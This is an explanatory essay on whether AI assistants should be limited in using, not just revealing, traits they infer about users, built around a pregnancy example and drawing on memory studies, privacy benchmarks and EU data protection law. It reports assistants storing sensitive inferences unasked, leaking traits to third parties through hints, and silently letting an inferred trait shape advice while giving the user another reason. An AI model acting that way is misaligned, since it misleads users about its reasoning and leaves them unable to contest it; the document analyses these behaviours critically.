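# Limiting how AI assistants use what they infer about their users, and not only what they reveal

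## How assistants come to hold inferred traits, and where a limit can apply

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to what they receive. Early versions started each conversation with no information from previous ones. Most of the big assistants now keep information about a user between conversations, and several can also look through the user's email, photos or search history. An *inferred trait* is something an assistant can conclude about the user from this material without being told, such as an illness, a rough income or a political leaning.

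Rules about revealing personal information are long-standing, but people agree much less about whether an assistant may let an inferred trait shape an answer that never mentions it. Some think limits on revealing traits are enough. Others want limits on using them as well, some would stop the assistant from inferring them at all, and others would leave the matter to the user's own settings.

Over several weeks, a woman asks her assistant about folic acid, wider shoes and how to fall asleep on her left side. She never mentions a pregnancy, but the assistant concludes that she is pregnant. She then asks it to write to her employer about a work trip in the spring, and the letter might reveal the pregnancy. She also asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Doctors generally advise against ibuprofen in pregnancy, especially in the later months, so using the inferred trait could protect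 her. Finally, she asks whether she should go for a promotion. If the assistant suggests waiting a year, the pregnancy may be the whole reason, and she could not tell that from the wording.

### Statements and conclusions

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two hops from what the woman wrote to what the assistant concluded about her. On the first hop, the system extracts facts from her messages, for instance that she wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. On the second, it adds general knowledge about workplaces and illness to work out her position in the firm, her relationship with the manager and something about her health, none of which she stated. The paper uses "memory" only for the product of the first hop and "inference" only for the product of the second.

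Products mix the two, since a stored note can hold either. *Memory* therefore has a broader meaning below: text about a user that a system keeps from earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones. "Asked about folic acid" and "is pregnant" could both be memories, but only the second is an inferred trait.

An assistant can also draw a false conclusion from true facts. Woodward (2026) gives an example in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google's announcement of a feature that connects its assistant to a user's other Google data. If a man has hundreds of photos from a golf course, Gemini may assume that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son. Similarly, the woman asking about folic acid may be shopping for her sister.

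### Three places where a trait can sit

The most visible place where an assistant holds an inferred trait is a saved memory entry, a short sentence such as "User is pregnant" that stays in the account until somebody removes it.

A trait can also be in the prompt, the full text that the model receives before it answers, only part of which the user types. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, Sampson and Bogen (2025) describe what the surrounding software can add: earlier messages or summaries of them, account details such as a date of birth, and documents found by a search while the model prepares its answer (retrieval-augmented generation). The software can also add a *user profile*, a short description of the user that comes before the question. Some profiles come from user modelling, in which other AI models condense a person's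 behaviour into a compact form, often a long string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen warn that it can be hard to work out which characteristics that compact form contains.

None of this changes the underlying model. Two users talk to the same model with different text in front of their questions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article for the law firm ZwillGen, describes an AI that remembers as a system designed to read selected notes. Developers can retrain a model on one person's data, but Sampson and Bogen report that developers mostly do this for groups of users or whole fields of work.

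The prompt matters because it can contain evidence of a trait that nobody has explicitly recorded. If the software retrieves the woman's old questions about folic acid and sleep, the model can infer again that she is pregnant. Deleting the entry "User is pregnant" would not prevent this, because the questions would still be stored.

A model may also hold inferred traits in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it works through a text. This needs no memory feature, because the cues in a single message can be enough. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) and *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict users' age, gender and social class from activations. However, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) matched the 2024 accuracies using only the wording of the conversations, so those accuracies do not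 establish that the model forms a picture of its user.

Users can read and delete saved entries, but they can rarely see everything that went into a prompt, and they cannot see the model's activations at all.

### What ChatGPT saved about 80 people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about its users. Outsiders normally have no access to such records, so the researchers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. They used Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to find 80 regular ChatGPT users who requested their chat histories and donated them. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. ChatGPT saved its memories through an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a recognisable line in the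 exported files. The researchers searched for that line and recovered every entry, along with the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries in the accounts of 65 of the 80 people.

ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that" in the user's message. This method would miss requests phrased differently, but it would have to miss a great many for most entries to have been requested.

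The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents of each entry. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity. It labelled 7% as containing data from the GDPR's "special categories", which include health, religion and political opinions and which the law protects more strictly. 54% of participants had at least one entry with special-category data, and 35% had at least one about their health. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information unless a user asked. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of two researchers 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100 entries that they labelled by hand.

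The labels were more reliable for psychological content, with 93% agreement, and such content was also more common. About 52% of entries recorded a state of mind, usually a wish or goal, and less often an intention, emotion or belief. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure over big career decisions. Much of this information falls outside any legal list of sensitive data, and it is arguably more revealing than a name.

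GPT-4o also rated how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One participant had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Another wanted cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels through diet. At most, then, 23% of the entries went beyond what people had said. The true share of inferred traits is probably lower, because some low ratings went to entries based on uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access, and some "inferred" entries only described what a user was reading about.

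Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the entries are directly grounded in what users wrote. That number deserves some caution because it measures how many of an entry's words also occur in the user's history, which includes earlier memory entries. The overlap is 63% when entries are compared only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when compared only with the message that triggered the entry. The researchers suspect that old entries influence new ones. If so, an early wrong guess could shape a later entry and then count as evidence for it.

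The sample was small, nearly three-quarters male and almost entirely from the United States and Europe. ChatGPT's memory has also changed since. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving entries in 2024 and at first wrote them only during a conversation, usually in response to a strong cue. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. The 2026 version bases the whole memory on that process. An experiment by Dash and colleagues hints that drawing on more of users' chats may increase the share of sensitive and psychological entries. They had open models imitate how ChatGPT writes memories and ran them on users' prompts in general, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between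 32% and 35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to between 55% and 59%.

### How the main assistants remember now

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may not include everything. A personalised answer may also come with a list of sources, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor behind the answer.

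Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default it does not store topics such as health, race, religion or politics. Users can choose to allow these, but Claude won't store some others even on request, including criminal history and immigration status. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats, through a separate setting. So in the pregnancy example, Claude would by default save no entry about the pregnancy, but a search could still find the questions about folic acid in the chat history.

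Google's approach depends more on retrieval. A person's emails and photos far exceed what a model can take in at once, so the system selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant to the request. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) calls this "context packing". Users must choose to connect their apps. After that, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines whether past chats or app data could help with a given answer. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini makes errors. It may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or infer that the user likes heavy metal from a receipt for tickets he bought as a present for his brother.

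Microsoft's Copilot remembers conversations and can also use data from Bing, MSN and the Edge browser. Microsoft has separate settings for personalised answers, model training and advertising, so a user who turns off personalised answers may still see personalised ads. Meta AI saves details on request or by itself, but it saves certain topics only when the user explicitly asks. Meta also personalises answers by age, gender and the interests it derives from a person's activity on its platforms, even if the user has never mentioned any of these in a chat.

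Meta's newer agent, Muse, goes further. It makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details that a person mentioned only once, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) describes Muse's internal instructions, which WIRED obtained. Under these instructions, Muse should keep a page on every person in the user's life, with hourly updates, covering among other things how close that person is to the user and what the relationship appears to need. Muse should leave a page blank rather than invent details, but an entry on what a friendship needs is still an inference, and it concerns someone who may never have used the product.

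Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, describes the resulting record as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". This description overstates the case for the saved entries in the 2,050-entry study, most of which repeated or paraphrased the user. It better fits summaries that a background process writes from months of chats.

### Three kinds of limit

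Monteiro and colleagues distinguish three points at which a user may want control over an inference: when the system generates it, while the platform keeps it, and when the platform shares it. An answer shaped by an inferred trait and read only by the user does not fit well under any of these, so sorting limits by what they govern is clearer.

An *inference limit* is a rule against inferring a trait of the user or storing that inference. A *use limit* is a rule on whether a trait may influence an answer, even one that doesn't mention it. A *disclosure limit* is a rule on whether, when and to whom an assistant may reveal a trait.

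Existing product rules do not always fit a single category. Anthropic's default on sensitive topics limits either inference itself or only the storage of what is inferred. Google's rule is that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss such data if asked. That could mean that Gemini does not draw the conclusion, does not act on it, or does not mention it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. OpenAI presents telling ChatGPT not to *use* the information as another way of doing the same thing, but an assistant could stop mentioning a pregnancy and still take it into account.

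An assistant can reveal an inferred trait to a third party, such as an employer, an advertiser or a shop, or to the user, for example by opening a reply with "Since you're pregnant". Telling the user can harm her if someone else is looking at the screen, or if the guess is wrong and she has been trying for a child for years. It also lets her see what the assistant has assumed and correct it. Keeping the pregnancy from her employer protects her, but if the assistant also keeps its guess from her and goes on using it, she has no chance to object.

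For the letter about the spring trip, a limit on disclosure to third parties provides most of the protection the user needs. The assistant can ask for different dates without giving a reason. It has to be careful about more than the word "pregnant", though, because the employer may learn just as much from a request to avoid all flights after a certain month.

The ibuprofen question is a harder case for use limits. Under a strict limit, an assistant would have to answer as if it had not inferred that the user is pregnant, and might recommend the drug. It could avoid this by warning every user that ibuprofen is a poor choice in pregnancy, or by asking her whether she is pregnant, neither of which requires an inferred trait. That works for a common drug with a well-known risk, but less well when there are many relevant risks and a reply listing them all would bury the one that applies to her.

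In the promotion example, a disclosure limit would not restrict the assistant, because no third party learns anything and the reply need not mention pregnancy. The assistant might advise the user to wait because she has been in her post for only eight months, or because it expects her to be on leave by the summer, and its reply could be the same either way.

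## The case that limits on disclosure are enough

On one view, nothing has gone wrong in the promotion example. The woman asked for advice and got it, and nobody learned that she is pregnant. If the advice was poor, that is a fault in the advice, but her privacy is intact. Supporters of this view would strictly limit whom an assistant may tell about a trait, but otherwise let it use the trait silently.

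### Privacy as appropriate flow

Researchers who test assistants for privacy often start from *contextual integrity*, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, such as housing, friendship, health care or work. A tenant who gives a landlord details of her finances loses no privacy, because landlords normally ask for them. But if a friend tells others about the tenant's troubled marriage, the friend breaches her privacy.

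Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). She illustrates the least obvious of these, the transmission principle, with a video camera in a public street. The camera removes the condition of reciprocity, because people can see a passer-by who sees them but cannot see who is watching through the camera. This is true even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

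PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a guide to applying the theory, begins with the setting, then describes the flow of information and compares it with the norms. For the letter about the spring trip, the setting is employment, the subject is the woman, the sender is the assistant writing in her name, the recipient is her employer, and the type of information is health. The usual transmission principle is that an employee announces a pregnancy herself, when she chooses. A letter that mentions the pregnancy breaks this norm, because she asked only for help with a trip. The same sentence would be fine if the recipient were her midwife, or if she had asked the assistant to announce the news, so a simple list of forbidden topics could not separate these cases.

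The promotion request is harder to describe in these terms. If the flow runs from the assistant to the woman, she is both subject and recipient, and she learns nothing new about herself. But one could also treat the assistant as a recipient, so that health information from one conversation has flowed into another about her career. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a discussion in which researchers in this field noted that AI agents complicate the traditional understanding of senders and receivers. Nissenbaum herself asks whether the norms for a piece of data are sufficient for what someone later infers from it. So the theory supports limits on disclosure but does not imply that they are enough.

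### Why stop at disclosure

The best argument for limiting only disclosure is that exposure is the clearest harm. An employer who learns that a woman is pregnant may pass her over, and she cannot make the employer forget it. It is less clear that she loses any privacy when software processes the same fact and no person sees it. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *weak access*, in which something acquires personal information, from *strong access*, in which someone perceives or understands it. It cites the philosopher Macnish's view that only strong access bears on privacy, so a camera's recording does not in itself count as the relevant kind of access. On that view, an assistant that silently adjusts its answers does not reduce the user's privacy.

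Register and colleagues, however, think weak access also matters, because an algorithm can use personal information to refuse someone a mortgage without any human involvement. This is a problem for the disclosure-only position, since the use of the information harms the applicant even if nobody discloses it. A defender could reply that a lender's interests differ from the applicant's, whereas an assistant is supposed to work for its user. But that reply holds only to the extent that the assistant's advice is good for the user.

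Disclosure limits are also easier to test. A tester can look for the pregnancy in the text of an answer, but finding out whether it influenced an answer that never mentions it takes more work. Disclosure limits also keep much of the benefit of memory, because the assistant can still use what it doesn't reveal. When the woman asks about her sore back, the assistant can suggest a heat pad and leave out ibuprofen, which protects her without putting the word "pregnant" on a screen that a colleague might see.

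Few authors argue at length that limits on disclosure are enough, but many benchmarks are built on that assumption. A benchmark that scores only what an output reveals counts any other use of the information as acceptable. For example, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*, tested assistants on filling in web forms, where the concern is what an assistant shares with third parties. Prompting models to reason with the theory of contextual integrity gave strong results on this task. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, object that research on language models often applies the theory without its fundamental tenets. Other benchmarks cover whether a model should apply a memory at all, but the two discussed next are about what reaches a recipient.

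### What assistants tell third parties

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep stored facts out of messages where they do not belong. A language model invented ten people with about 147 facts each, on subjects such as money, health, housing and legal trouble. The test also had 49 tasks, each with a recipient, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. The model being tested received all the facts about a person and wrote the message.

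The researchers used GPT-5 to label which facts belonged in which message. It did this in three roles taken from long-running surveys of attitudes to privacy: someone who distrusts organisations with personal data, someone who weighs risks against benefits, and someone who is unconcerned. It labelled each pair of fact and task ten times in each role, and the researchers kept only the pairs for which all 30 labels agreed. On average, a task had about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. This method picks out flagrant violations, but the labels still rely on one model to represent social norms, and GPT-5 was also among the models tested.

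The researchers gave each model five attempts at each task and counted a violation if it revealed a fact even once in a task where that fact did not belong. They chose this worst-case measure because small risks add up. If each message has an independent 2% chance of revealing a fact, 40 messages have about a 55% chance of revealing it at least once. With one attempt per task, the share of facts that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the share after 40 tasks was 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts when given the same prompt again.

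GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15%, but it included only 44% of the facts its messages needed. Qwen-3 32B included 58%, but its violation rate was 69%. One message to a landlord about a lease gave the date the sender's nursing licence was suspended. Models often chose the right subject but shared too much about it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial details the office needed, but also some it didn't need. When the researchers told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it revealed less of everything, including the facts the task required.

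All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The study also missed leaks by implication, because the model that judged the messages had instructions to ignore anything implied and count a fact only if the message explicitly stated its entire value. A letter asking the employer to avoid all flights after a certain month would not have counted as a leak.

### What recipients can work out

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) looked for such hints in *InferPriv*. They also used ten invented people, and added three records to the stored memory about each person that pointed to one sensitive trait, such as pregnancy, diabetes, a religion or a low income. Models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. A separate model read only the reply and guessed up to three of the user's private traits. The researchers scored only tasks that a model could complete without accommodating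 anything in the sensitive records, and subtracted a baseline, the rate of correct guesses for replies written without those records.

Models still gave traits away when instructed not to overshare. GPT-6.1 Sol never named a trait, but the reader's first guess was right in 21% of cases. The figure was 15% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also named traits in fewer than 1% of cases. Here too, a case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the trait away. For pregnancy, the clues included requests for pasteurised food, alcohol-free drinks, an aisle seat and restroom access.

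The researchers also removed each trait's name from the records and left only the evidence, so a tax record listed insulin and glucose monitors without the word "diabetes". This is close to having to infer the trait. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the leak rate hardly changed, at 20.6% compared with 21.0%. More reasoning did not reduce leaks much either.

The contrast between naming and hinting is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted a trait as named only if the reply contained a word from a short list. Mentioning insulin did not count as naming diabetes, and requesting a kosher meal did not count as naming Judaism, though most people would call both disclosures. The guessing model was also told to look for private traits, unlike a hotel clerk. An employer, though, knows the woman and can combine a strange request with other signs.

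Huang and colleagues suggest that assistants can still use such traits. For example, an assistant booking a room for a user with diabetes could ask whether it has a refrigerator, without mentioning medication. If a reply might still reveal the trait, the assistant should explain the risk and get the user's approval before sending it. This is about the most explicit version of the disclosure-only position in this research, since it lets the assistant act on the diabetes as long as the recipient cannot tell that the user has it.

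### When only the user reads the answer

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) asked whether an assistant that consults its memory leads users to say more about themselves. If it does, the stored record becomes more revealing to anyone who later obtains it.

The researchers simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, including age, income, citizenship and disability. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two open models, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, each served as the assistant. Each user made 80 everyday requests in separate sessions, and the assistant wrote a summary after every session. In one condition, but not the other, it could read its earlier summaries while talking to the user. The summaries accumulated in both. After every fifth session,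 the same model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. The researchers call the weighted share of correct guesses *leakage*. Attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income, get less weight.

After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59% with memory and 53% without, so most of the leaked information would have been in the record even without memory. But the gap generally grew over the sessions and was wider when stronger models did the guessing.

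To explain the gap, the researchers looked for *mentions*. A response mentions an attribute if it states a value for the user, asks the user to confirm one, or presupposes one. Of the responses written with memory, 38.1% carried forward a value from an earlier session. Users confirmed the value in 28% of their reactions and let it pass in 66%. The next summary could then record it more firmly than before. In one simulation, a user brought up changing shifts, the assistant assumed in a later session that the user did shift work, and the user agreed and added a detail.

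This process reinforces itself. For ten sessions, the researchers had another model remove every mention of some attributes from the assistant's replies. Users' first disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as one would predict from each mention's effect on the user's next message alone.

Users could not easily get out of the loop, since correcting a wrong value means giving the right one. Refusing to discuss the subject was also informative. When users were told not to state their attributes, those without health insurance refused to discuss insurance 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those with it. After a refusal, the model's next guess was right for 41% of uninsured users, up from 27%, but for only 71% of insured users, down from 90%. So the guesses shifted towards "not insured" whether or not that was true. The same happened with citizenship, disability, unemployment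 and low income. The simulated users chose when to refuse, so these are correlations, and they reflect what Claude treats as sensitive.

A pilot with eight people gave some support for the main result. The assistant's memory was on for half of their 30 sessions, and for every participant the model inferred more attributes for the first time in those sessions than in the others. Participants left 80% of mentions uncorrected and rarely refused. For seven of the eight, the model got something right that they could not remember telling it. The pilot is too small to show how large the effect is in real use.

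The researchers then tried several remedies with the two open models. The most successful was a prompt instruction that listed the 24 attributes and told the assistant not to state them, presuppose them or ask the user to confirm them, unless the user raised them in the current conversation. The assistant could still draw on what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred. The other remedies used software to strip identifying clues from the user's messages or from the stored summaries.

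| Condition | Responses with a mention | Leakage | Coherence (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 54% | 58% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Memory with the instruction | 12% | 53% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Memory with anonymised messages | 35% | 49% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Memory with anonymised summaries | 39% | 51% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| No memory | 31% | 53% | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The instruction removed the extra leakage that memory causes and kept most of the gain in quality, while anonymisation lost most of the gain in coherence (how well a response fits what the user said in earlier sessions). The instruction also mostly worked against stronger guessing models, although with one of them the reduction in leakage for Qwen3.8-27B was not statistically significant.

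The helpfulness score cannot establish that users lose little under a disclosure limit, because the model that gave the scores was told to ignore how well a response fitted personal circumstances the user had not stated in that session. If the woman asked about her sore back without mentioning a pregnancy, a reply recommending ibuprofen could get full marks. The study therefore provides little evidence about what users lose when an assistant stops acting on traits they have not mentioned, which is where silent use would be most valuable.

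### What silent use remains

The definition of a mention makes it hard to limit disclosure without also limiting use. Kaneko and colleagues count a *presupposition* as a mention, and by their definition a response presupposes a trait if its content is appropriate only for some values of that trait, even if it never states the trait. Much silent tailoring fits this definition, so a disclosure limit that covers presuppositions is already a partial use limit. Their instruction also restricts use directly, since it ends, "Tailor your help to what the user says in this conversation." The experiment did not test that sentence separately from the rest of the instruction.

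There is good reason to include presuppositions, because a tailored answer discloses the inference behind it, at least when the tailoring is specific enough. If an assistant tells the woman to skip the sushi at a work dinner, it reveals its inference that she is pregnant almost as clearly as if it had said so, and a colleague reading over her shoulder could draw the same conclusion. The replies that Huang and colleagues collected revealed traits to third parties this way.

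Suppose the assistant must follow a strict disclosure limit when the woman asks about the promotion, and that it is inclined to tell her to wait because it has inferred that she is pregnant. It cannot tell her to apply next year when she is back at work, because that advice makes sense only for someone who is about to go on leave. It also cannot make checking the new job's parental leave policy its only suggestion. It could include parental leave in a general list of things to check, along with pay, hours and travel, since that list would suit almost any applicant.

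The assistant could still tell her to wait because she has been in her post for only eight months. That advice would make sense for anyone with the same record and assumes nothing about pregnancy. But the pregnancy decided the answer if the assistant would have told a colleague with that record to apply now.

Under a strict limit on disclosure, the assistant can use an inferred trait only to choose among answers that would each suit someone without that trait. It can still let the woman's pregnancy settle a close call, change the order of the options, weaken its encouragement or leave a possibility out. This is awkward for the disclosure-only position, because the limit prevents only the tailoring that she could have noticed and challenged.

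Even an assistant's choice of advice may reveal something about its users to an observer who sees enough answers. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) found that traits held in memory leave statistical traces in ordinary outputs, and that judges who read only the text miss them. If an assistant is more likely to tell pregnant users to wait, its advice carries some information about who is pregnant. A strict ban on revealing anything would therefore forbid an assistant from using an inference in any way that changes its answers.

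A defender of disclosure limits can avoid that conclusion with a narrower rule, which forbids an answer only if an ordinary reader could work out the inference from that answer alone. This rule would work well for the letter to the employer, including the revealing request about flights. It would also allow the assistant to base its advice to wait a year on the woman's pregnancy, as long as it gave her a different reason.

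## The case for limiting use: what purpose-limitation law requires

If the assistant advises the woman to wait a year for the promotion and mentions only her eight months in the post, she can argue about the eight months, but she has no reason to mention that she plans a short leave or that the folic acid was for her sister, because she doesn't know that pregnancy affected the advice.

The main argument for a use limit starts with the fact that a disclosure limit hides an inference's influence without removing it, and people can contest an influence only if they can see it. If the assistant had been free to mention its guess, it might have written "since you'll be on leave by the summer", and she would have caught any mistake at once.

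Wrong guesses are a particular worry because they can last. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a good bakery for a friend. A memory system that infers too readily could save the assumption that the user is no longer allergic, and every later restaurant tip may then be based on it.

People don't always challenge an influence they can see. In the small pilot by Kaneko and colleagues, participants did not correct most of the assistant's mentions. Human advisers also act on things they don't say. A friend who suspects a woman is pregnant may steer her towards an easier year without explaining why. But the woman chose that friend, knows roughly what the friend thinks about work and children, and can ask for the friend's reasons. One assistant also advises millions of people, so a bias in its advice to pregnant users would affect many careers.

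A more serious difficulty is that the argument does not quite support a ban on use, because the assistant could instead make the trait's influence visible by telling the user about it. Sometimes that is better, but it can also expose or hurt her. The argument does support a narrower rule that if an assistant should not mention a trait to the user, it should not let that trait shape the answer either. This would still prevent the assistant from using such a trait without mentioning it, which the disclosure-only position allows.

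### Purposes under the GDPR

Legislators wrote rules on use long before AI assistants existed. The fullest official account of the European rules is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that advised the EU until 2018. The opinion traces purpose limitation to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution on private databanks, which treated use and disclosure as separate matters. Under the resolution, the keeper of a databank needed authorisation to use information for a purpose other than the one for which it was stored, or to pass it to third parties.

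The GDPR's definition of "processing" lists use and disclosure separately, so a company needs a legal basis for using personal data even if the data never leaves its servers. The central rule, *purpose limitation*, is in Article 5(1)(b), which appears in CNPD's *CHAPTER II*, the Luxembourg data protection regulator's online copy of the GDPR's basic principles. Companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

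A company must specify its purpose by the time it collects the data, in enough detail for others to tell which uses it covers. The Working Party considered "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" too vague without more detail. It also warned against naming one broad purpose to justify uses that have little to do with the original one. If a company's stated purpose is vague or misleading, regulators should work out the real purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect.

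Everything a company does with data after collecting it, including storing it, counts as further processing and must be compatible with the purpose it was collected for. The Working Party gives the example of a shop that delivers a weekly box of vegetables. Using a customer's address for the deliveries is obviously compatible. Using her purchase history to send her offers for dairy products, or giving her details to a butcher, requires some analysis to decide whether it is compatible. Secretly using data about customers' computers to give Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users is very probably incompatible.

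Article 6(4) of the GDPR contains the test for the cases in between. A company can skip the test if the person consents to the new purpose, or if a law that meets certain conditions allows it. Otherwise it must consider at least the following:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the company
- the nature of the data, in particular whether it belongs to a special category such as health
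- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption

The list closely follows one that the Working Party had recommended to legislators, so the Working Party's opinion is a useful guide, although it was never binding and interprets the directive that the GDPR replaced. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), writing on machine learning, likewise describe the GDPR as allowing a change of purpose only under narrow conditions.

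Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) point out in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the principles in Article 5 of the GDPR still apply after a person has consented. A company with consent to use data for one purpose still has to keep to that purpose and use no more data than the purpose requires.

### The store that predicted pregnancies

One of the Working Party's examples is close to the woman's situation. A department store uses software to analyse loyalty card purchases, predict whether a customer is pregnant and how many months along she is, and adapt its offers to match. Its terms say only that it may use card data for "marketing purposes". A father complains that so many advertisements for pregnancy products have arrived at the family home that he became suspicious, and that he has found out his teenage daughter is three months pregnant.

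The Working Party found a strong indication of incompatibility, mainly because of how the store processed the data and the lack of safeguards such as transparency and genuine consent. The problem was that the store combined harmless purchases to predict a pregnancy, using a secret method that many customers would find objectionable.

A disclosure limit would have helped this family. The store could have mixed its pregnancy coupons with offers for garden furniture, and the father might never have noticed. But the Working Party's main objection would apply, because the store would still secretly make the same prediction and act on it.

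The opinion contrasts this with a chain of gardening shops that offers a loyal customer 30% off a new lawnmower just as her old one begins to fail. That offer also depends on an inference, but the customer had chosen personalised discounts over general ones, could look up her purchase history, and could read how the shop calculated its offers. Nothing about the inference would surprise her. Purpose limitation therefore allows companies to act on some inferences, depending on whether the person could have expected the inference and had a real choice about it.

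People's expectations also depend on the service. The Working Party notes that email, diaries and life-logging apps may hold very personal information, so their users may expect stricter limits on further use. An assistant's chat history can contain the same material.

### When an inference is sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR is stricter. It prohibits processing special categories of data, which also include sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. For years it was unclear whether Article 9 covered inferred traits.

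The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), named after Lithuania's Chief Ethics Commission. Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, and the commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from that name, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

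The Court held that publishing data from which people could deduce someone's sexual orientation is processing of special-category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions or religious beliefs, which fits deduction well enough, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which might require a more direct link. The Court refused to draw that distinction because the GDPR elsewhere defines data concerning health as data that *reveal* information about a person's health, and because a narrow reading would defeat the aim of giving sensitive matters extra protection.

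That ruling was about publication, a form of disclosure, but its reasoning was about which data Article 9 covers, and Article 9 prohibits processing of every kind. Later judgments went further. According to the law firm Härting's article *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. Arthur Cox's *Summary of 2024's key CJEU data protection judgments* describes a case about medicines sold online without prescription, in which the Court treated customers' orders as health data even where it was only likely that the medicine was for the buyer.

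On this reading, the woman's questions about folic acid are probably health data already, even if she was asking for her sister. Article 9 would then apply even if the provider never saved the entry "User is pregnant". The provider would need an exception, and the realistic one for a commercial assistant is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. The vital interests exception covers only people incapable of consenting. The medical care exception requires a professional with a duty of secrecy, or someone under a similar duty.

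Leaving ibuprofen out of an answer because the user seems to be pregnant probably also requires her explicit consent, even though the purpose is to protect her. The law makes no general exception for uses that benefit the person.

Article 9 also leaves large gaps. Its list omits income, debts, loneliness and fear of failure, and Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saved far more about users' states of mind than about anything in the special categories. The main constraint on using traits like these is the more flexible compatibility test.

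### Pending changes in the EU

These rules nearly changed in November 2025, when the European Commission prepared its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2025) describes a leaked draft that would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait. Inferred traits would have lost the extra protection, so a pregnancy deduced from questions about folic acid would no longer have counted as sensitive.

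The Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the change the most controversial part of the leaked version. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

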